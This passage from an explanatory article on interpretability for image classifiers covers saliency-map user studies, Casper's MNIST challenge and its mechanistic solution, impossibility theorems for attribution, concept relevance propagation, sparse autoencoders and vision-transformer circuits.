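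*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from 2026, reports that Grad-CAM raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on 912 images and cut their time by 25 per cent. But they read each scan without the map first, so part of both improvements could come from seeing the scan again.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven other radiologists assessed maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They called the highlights "very broad and generic" and complained that some were in the wrong place. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust. This suggests that experts notice when a map looks wrong, though the study doesn't establish whether the fault lay in the model or only in the map.

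Two reviews differ on how often explanations help. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 user studies of saliency maps in the broad sense. It finds that the maps more often made no difference than helped, and that harm was not rare. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counts 23 positive results among 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. It also covers explanations other than maps, and some of its positive results may come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. One example is a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent in neurosurgical diagnosis with AI help that included SmoothGrad. If the lower figure is for doctors without any AI, the maps may have added little to the predictions.

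Doctors who diagnose better with a good model may still fail to detect a bad one. The 2024 review found that maps led people to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset the harm. That study comes closest to the engineer's problem with the hospital tag.

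Chapagai and colleagues themselves tested whether a computer could use the maps to spot errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, some on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. For each map, they calculated

(share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

The ratio is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image, so a chest that covers 60 per cent of the image and receives 90 per cent of the attribution has a ratio of 1.5. The test was how often a correct report of disease had a higher ratio than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. For the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, the result was 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. Using the network's own confidence instead of the ratio gave better results at all three, at 0.65, 0.61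 and 0.69.

Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence did not help meaningfully at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the original hospital, after accounting for confidence, errors were slightly more common when the map was concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi the relation was reversed. This is strong evidence against using the ratio to flag errors. It is weaker evidence about people who read the maps, because they might notice lettering or a tube that the ratio ignores.

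### A shortcut in plain sight

The best evidence in favour of the maps comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a study of how well people can predict a classifier's answers. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed 723 of them after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. One control group saw no maps while studying the images. Another saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous, made without reference to the classifier.

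The researchers used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves from two plant families, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Conspicuous areas | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
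| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions by 21 percentage points over no map. Across all three rounds, SmoothGrad and occlusion also gave significant improvements. People without maps saw the same pictures and answers but had much more trouble working out the rule. The useless maps didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from having something extra to look at. These results from 242 people are good evidence that maps can reveal a shortcut that is visible, confined to one part of the image and easy to recognise.

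However, Colin and colleagues did not ask anyone to report a fault. A participant could learn that the classifier treats snow as a sign of "wolf" without objecting to it. Half of the examples were also misclassified, which makes a shortcut easier to notice than it would be with a classifier that is usually right.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves, though less, but no map helped on the foxes. Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that the pointing game was a poor predictor of how well people judged the labels. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps did not help on the foxes because the highlighted parts of the two species look so similar. Someone who learns that the classifier used the ears still doesn't know whether it responded to their shape, size or colour.

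## What does a map leave out even when it is right?

An attribution map shows where the evidence for a decision lies, but not the rule by which the network turned that evidence into a score. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between two lines of research. Attribution methods grew out of efforts to explain why a model made one particular decision, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a network to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. A puzzle with handwritten digits shows the difference clearly, because its author knew the rule and kept it secret.

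### A classifier with secret labels

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a small convolutional network and challenged people to work out what it did. He had invented a rule that puts about half of the MNIST images in class 1 and the rest in class 0, and trained the network on 50,000 images labelled this way. The network labelled 95.58 per cent of the test images correctly. Contestants got the network and the images but not the labels. They could use any method, including saliency maps, but had to support their answer by explaining how the network worked. Casper also gave them a hint, a picture of a handwritten 1.

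Casper later revealed the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. It adds up the differences in brightness between an image and the picture in the hint across all 784 pixels. The image belongs to class 1 if the total is small or large and to class 0 if it is medium, regardless of which digit the image shows.

The network did what Casper had trained it to do, so it had no fault and used no shortcut. But anyone who saw an accurate MNIST network and assumed it recognised digits would have misread its maps.

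### Looking inside the network

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle by applying principal component analysis to the network's last hidden layer. This layer has 200 units, so each image produces a list of 200 activations, and the two class scores are weighted sums of these. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which such lists vary most, and two directions accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the variation. When they plotted the images along these two directions, the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms, so two different kinds of image led to class 1.

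To find out what the arms stood for, they used feature visualisation. This is the search for a prototype from the first section, applied to a unit inside the network instead of a class score. The program changes an image step by step in the direction that raises the unit's activation a_k:

x ← x + η × ∂a_k/∂x

where η is a small step size. The final picture shows what excites the unit most.

The pictures for single units were clearer than the first ones, which were for whole directions in the plot and were hard to read. Some units' pictures showed a 1, and others showed its inverse, a dark 1 on a bright background. Units of the first kind were active along one arm of the V, and units of the second kind along the other. The 1 from Casper's hint was the outermost image on the first arm, and its inverse fitted the direction of the second. All of the important units pushed the decision towards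 class 1 when they were active, so class 0 was the result when neither kind was active.

By trial and error, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn turned this into a formula. If c is the hint picture, with 0 for blank and 1 for ink, and x is the image, with brightness from 0 to 255, then

s = Σ_i x_i × (c_i − 0.5)

Ink that falls on the 1 in the hint raises s, and ink elsewhere lowers it. Images with s between −17,305 and −7,762 belong to class 0, and all others to class 1. (A misprint in the original summary gives class 0 for both groups.) About 17,000 of the 60,000 training images match the 1 closely enough for class 1, and about 14,000 match its inverse. The formula gave the same answer as the network for 96.2 per cent of images.

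It is also equivalent to Casper's rule if the hint picture is purely black and white. With brightness from 0 to 1, an inked pixel of the hint adds 1 − x_i to the total difference and a blank one adds x_i, so

total difference = (number of inked pixels in the hint) − 2s

A medium value of s therefore means a medium difference.

### Testing the explanation

A formula can predict a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn claimed that 48 of the 200 units detect the 1, 31 detect its inverse and 121 do nothing useful. To test this, they first switched units off by setting their activations to zero. Switching off the inverse detectors put almost every image in class 1, which seemed to contradict their explanation.

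The cause was that these detectors have negative values when they find nothing. If a unit's value is −2 without a match and 3 with one, setting it to 0 looks like a partial match on every image. As with Integrated Gradients, zero was the wrong baseline. The detectors were then switched off by setting each unit to its lowest value over the dataset. Without the inverse detectors, the network did no better than chance on images that resembled the inverse, but its performance hardly changed on images that resembled the 1. Switching off the detectors for the 1 had the opposite effect.

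A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, replaces a unit's activation with its activation for another image, chosen so that the explanation predicts no change in the answer. For the 121 useless units, the replacement can come from any image. For a detector that should be inactive, it comes from another image on which that detector should be inactive, and for one that should be active, it comes from an image with nearly the same s. When all these replacements were made at once, with values of s that differed by no more than about 1 per cent, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same. The explanation therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the network's behaviour.

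Casper calls this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, though he regrets giving the picture as a hint. The hint let one person find the rule by experimenting with the network's answers, without looking inside the network.

His second puzzle was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that nobody could realistically recover the original rule from it. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating between nearby examples, so some networks may have no short rule to find.

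### Why a heatmap would not have given the rule

A smaller version of the first puzzle has four pixels and a hint picture of (1, 1, 0, 0). Let t = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. One classifier follows a rule like Casper's and chooses class 1 when this score is positive:

ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(−t − 1) − 0.5

Another measures only the amount of ink, with the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1.5. The table compares their scores and gradient-times-input maps.

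| Image | Score, hint rule | Score, ink rule | Map, hint rule | Map, ink rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

Both classifiers give the same score and the same map for each of the first two images, and every map correctly marks the ink that produced the score. Yet the classifiers disagree about the third image. Similarly, a map of Casper's network that highlighted the stroke of a 1 would look like the map of a good digit recogniser.

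Signed gradients hold more information. For the hint rule, they are (1, 1, −1, −1) on the first image and (−1, −1, 1, 1) on the second, which reveals the hint picture and its inverse. Someone who compared such maps across many images might have guessed that the network had two kinds of detector, but would still have had to work out how the network combined the detectors and where the limits of class 0 lay.

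### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some maps can fail even on simple questions about a single pixel, such as whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the score, or change it at all.

If an image has only one pixel, with a brightness of 0.6 and a baseline of 0, any method that satisfies completeness must give that pixel the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0.

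| Score | Attribution | Effect of slightly more brightness |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | Rises |
| 2x − 3 × ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0.6 | Falls |
| 1.5x − 1.5 × ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0.6 | No change |
| −0.5x + 1.5 × ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | Rises |

The first three functions have the same attribution but respond differently to a small change. The last has zero attribution, although the score depends on the pixel. The attribution adds up changes in the score all the way from the baseline to the image, so changes far from the image can mask how the score behaves close to it.

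The theorem extends this to networks with many pixels. Someone looks at the map and decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let p₁ be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all networks with the first behaviour, and p₂ the lowest chance over all networks with the second. Then, however the person reads the map,

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the map guarantees nothing better than guessing. The result holds under these conditions:

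- The method satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The pixel's value can vary continuously in both directions, and the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes in question.
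- The possible networks include ones that have either behaviour near the image and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
- The person knows only the map and wants a guarantee for every such network.

A blank pixel fails the second condition when the baseline is black, but Integrated Gradients then gives it a score of 0 for every network, so we can't learn anything about a particular network from that score either.

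The last condition limits how far the theorem applies in practice, because training might rarely produce the awkward networks that the proof needs. Bilodeau and colleagues respond by showing that for random functions of the form ax^n − x, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also tested convolutional networks trained on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, varying single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and checking whether the maps predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing.

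The experiment is less damaging than it sounds, because the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also did little better than guessing on images. One pixel usually has a tiny effect on a whole image, and people who read maps tend to look at strokes or tags. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment did not test groups.

For a small enough change to a pixel, the plain gradient can always distinguish a score that responds from one that barely does. The gradient fails the completeness axiom, but this question doesn't require it. How small the change must be depends on the network. In the second function of the table, for example, the slope is −1 only above 0.4.

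### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the network on many altered images. In their example, the question is whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, given a network whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs give a 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect if there is one, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels because the program has to search through their combinations.

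Pasting the copyright tag into a picture of a car was a test of this kind. It needed no such search, because the map had already suggested which change to try.

### Following relevance through one channel

Other methods are meant to identify which features a network used as well as where they are in the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) starts with ordinary relevance propagation. The backward pass stops at a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one chosen unit or feature map, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels.

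In the worked example of relevance propagation, x₂ received a relevance of 2 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. The pixel map shows only the total, 0, while separate maps for the two units show that x₂ counted for the class through h₁ and against it through h₂.

To find out what a feature map stands for, the program collects the images in which that feature map received the most relevance and crops them to the relevant parts. A person then names the feature map. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary attribution map mostly marked the head. The separate maps showed feature maps for a red spot and black eyes on the head and others for dots on the body, and the dotted texture mattered most.

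Achtibat and colleagues choose images by relevance because a feature map can be strongly active without affecting the decision. In VGG-16, several feature maps responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. The maps for round buttons counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts did the reverse. Their activations alone did not show this difference.

The same method uncovered a watermark in ImageNet photographs of safes. The network used it, but still recognised the safe after the researchers switched off the feature maps most relevant to the watermark. One of these feature maps also helped identify mops, whistles and can openers, whose photographs had similar watermarks. But it had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could harm the network.

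For a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, only one of which relied on a thick black border. They then asked people whether the border had affected a prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five methods tested.

| Explanation | Border mattered | Border did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
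| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Concept relevance propagation did clearly better, particularly at avoiding false alarms, but participants rated its explanations as the least clear. People who saw Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident, even though they were close to guessing. The participants knew about the border in advance, so the study does not show that concept relevance propagation helps people find a fault they do not suspect. The method also still depends on the propagation rules, including those that Sixt and colleagues criticised for losing information about the class.

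### One unit, several meanings

Naming a unit works only if it stands for one thing. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have found many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, suggests that even the focus of a class map can mislead. He reconstructed pictures from single feature maps deep in four convolutional networks and found that each retained much of the whole scene. Only the combination of positive and negative contributions focused on the object. For example, if the positive contributions are 5 on a bird and 4 on the background, and the negative ones are −2 and −4, the totals are 3 and 0. The background disappears from the map although it is present in both the positive and the negative contributions. The paper is a preprint by one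 independent researcher. He trained his method to reproduce the input image, which may favour scene content, though he limited the trained part to adjustments of scale and offset.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate the meanings. They resemble the dictionary of pen strokes used on watermarked digits, but they take apart a network's activations instead of an image's pixels. An encoder turns the activations e into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

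e ≈ Σ_k z_k × d_k + b

Each d_k is a learned direction, z_k is the amount of it present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately using few directions. Suppose two units have activations (0.7, 0.7). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce them with 0.7 of each, but if the dictionary also contains (0.7, 0.7), that direction alone is enough. Training therefore favors the single direction, which may represent a feature that neither unit represents by itself.

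*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, June 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a convolutional network that recognises aircraft. Some features matched visible parts of the aircraft, but others still had several meanings, and the method located them only coarsely.

### From features to circuits

A list of features still doesn't show how the network combines them. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that is meant to account for a particular result. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) notes that research on circuits is still much less common for image models than for language models. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), the circuits consist of connections between parts of a vision transformer, whereas most earlier circuits for image models consisted of neurons, feature maps or features.

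The largest study here is Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, from 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Both the researchers and 16 people outside the field found the features easier to interpret than single neurons. To link a feature u to a later feature d, they estimated its effect on the class score m as

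(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

where u₀ is the feature's median activation. This is much like gradient times input, with the median as a baseline. For a Granny Smith apple, the strongest links led from green colour and round shapes through round fruits to a feature specific to that kind of apple. A heatmap would show only that the apple mattered.

They tested the circuits on 1,500 photographs by keeping the chosen features and setting the others to their medians. In a standard vision transformer, the feature circuits recovered an average of 94.1 per cent of the original score across different circuit sizes, compared with 61.4 per cent for circuits of single neurons. Without a correction for noisy gradients, the feature circuits recovered 74.2 per cent.

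The circuit for "freight car" contained a feature for graffiti. Kim and colleagues switched off such features in seven classes with known shortcuts. The chance that the network scored a picture of the real object above one containing only the shortcut rose from 85.4 to 90.4 per cent, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the features affected its decisions, but weaker evidence that circuits reveal unsuspected faults, because the researchers chose classes with known problems and a person had to recognise which feature was the shortcut. The circuits also leave out what the attention layers do, and they average over positions in the image, which discards some of the information about location that an attribution map provides.

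The labels need checking too. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*) tested whether a description of a feature is good enough to predict when the feature will be active. A language model read captions of image patches along with the feature's activations and proposed a description. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The researchers scored the description by how well these predictions matched the actual activations, and supported the score with a user study. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how sparse its features are, correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so an autoencoder can do well on them and still have features that people can't interpret.

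According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers can check features against artificial scenes whose contents they know, but such scenes may be too simple to test larger autoencoders. Complex photographs rarely come with a reliable record of their contents.
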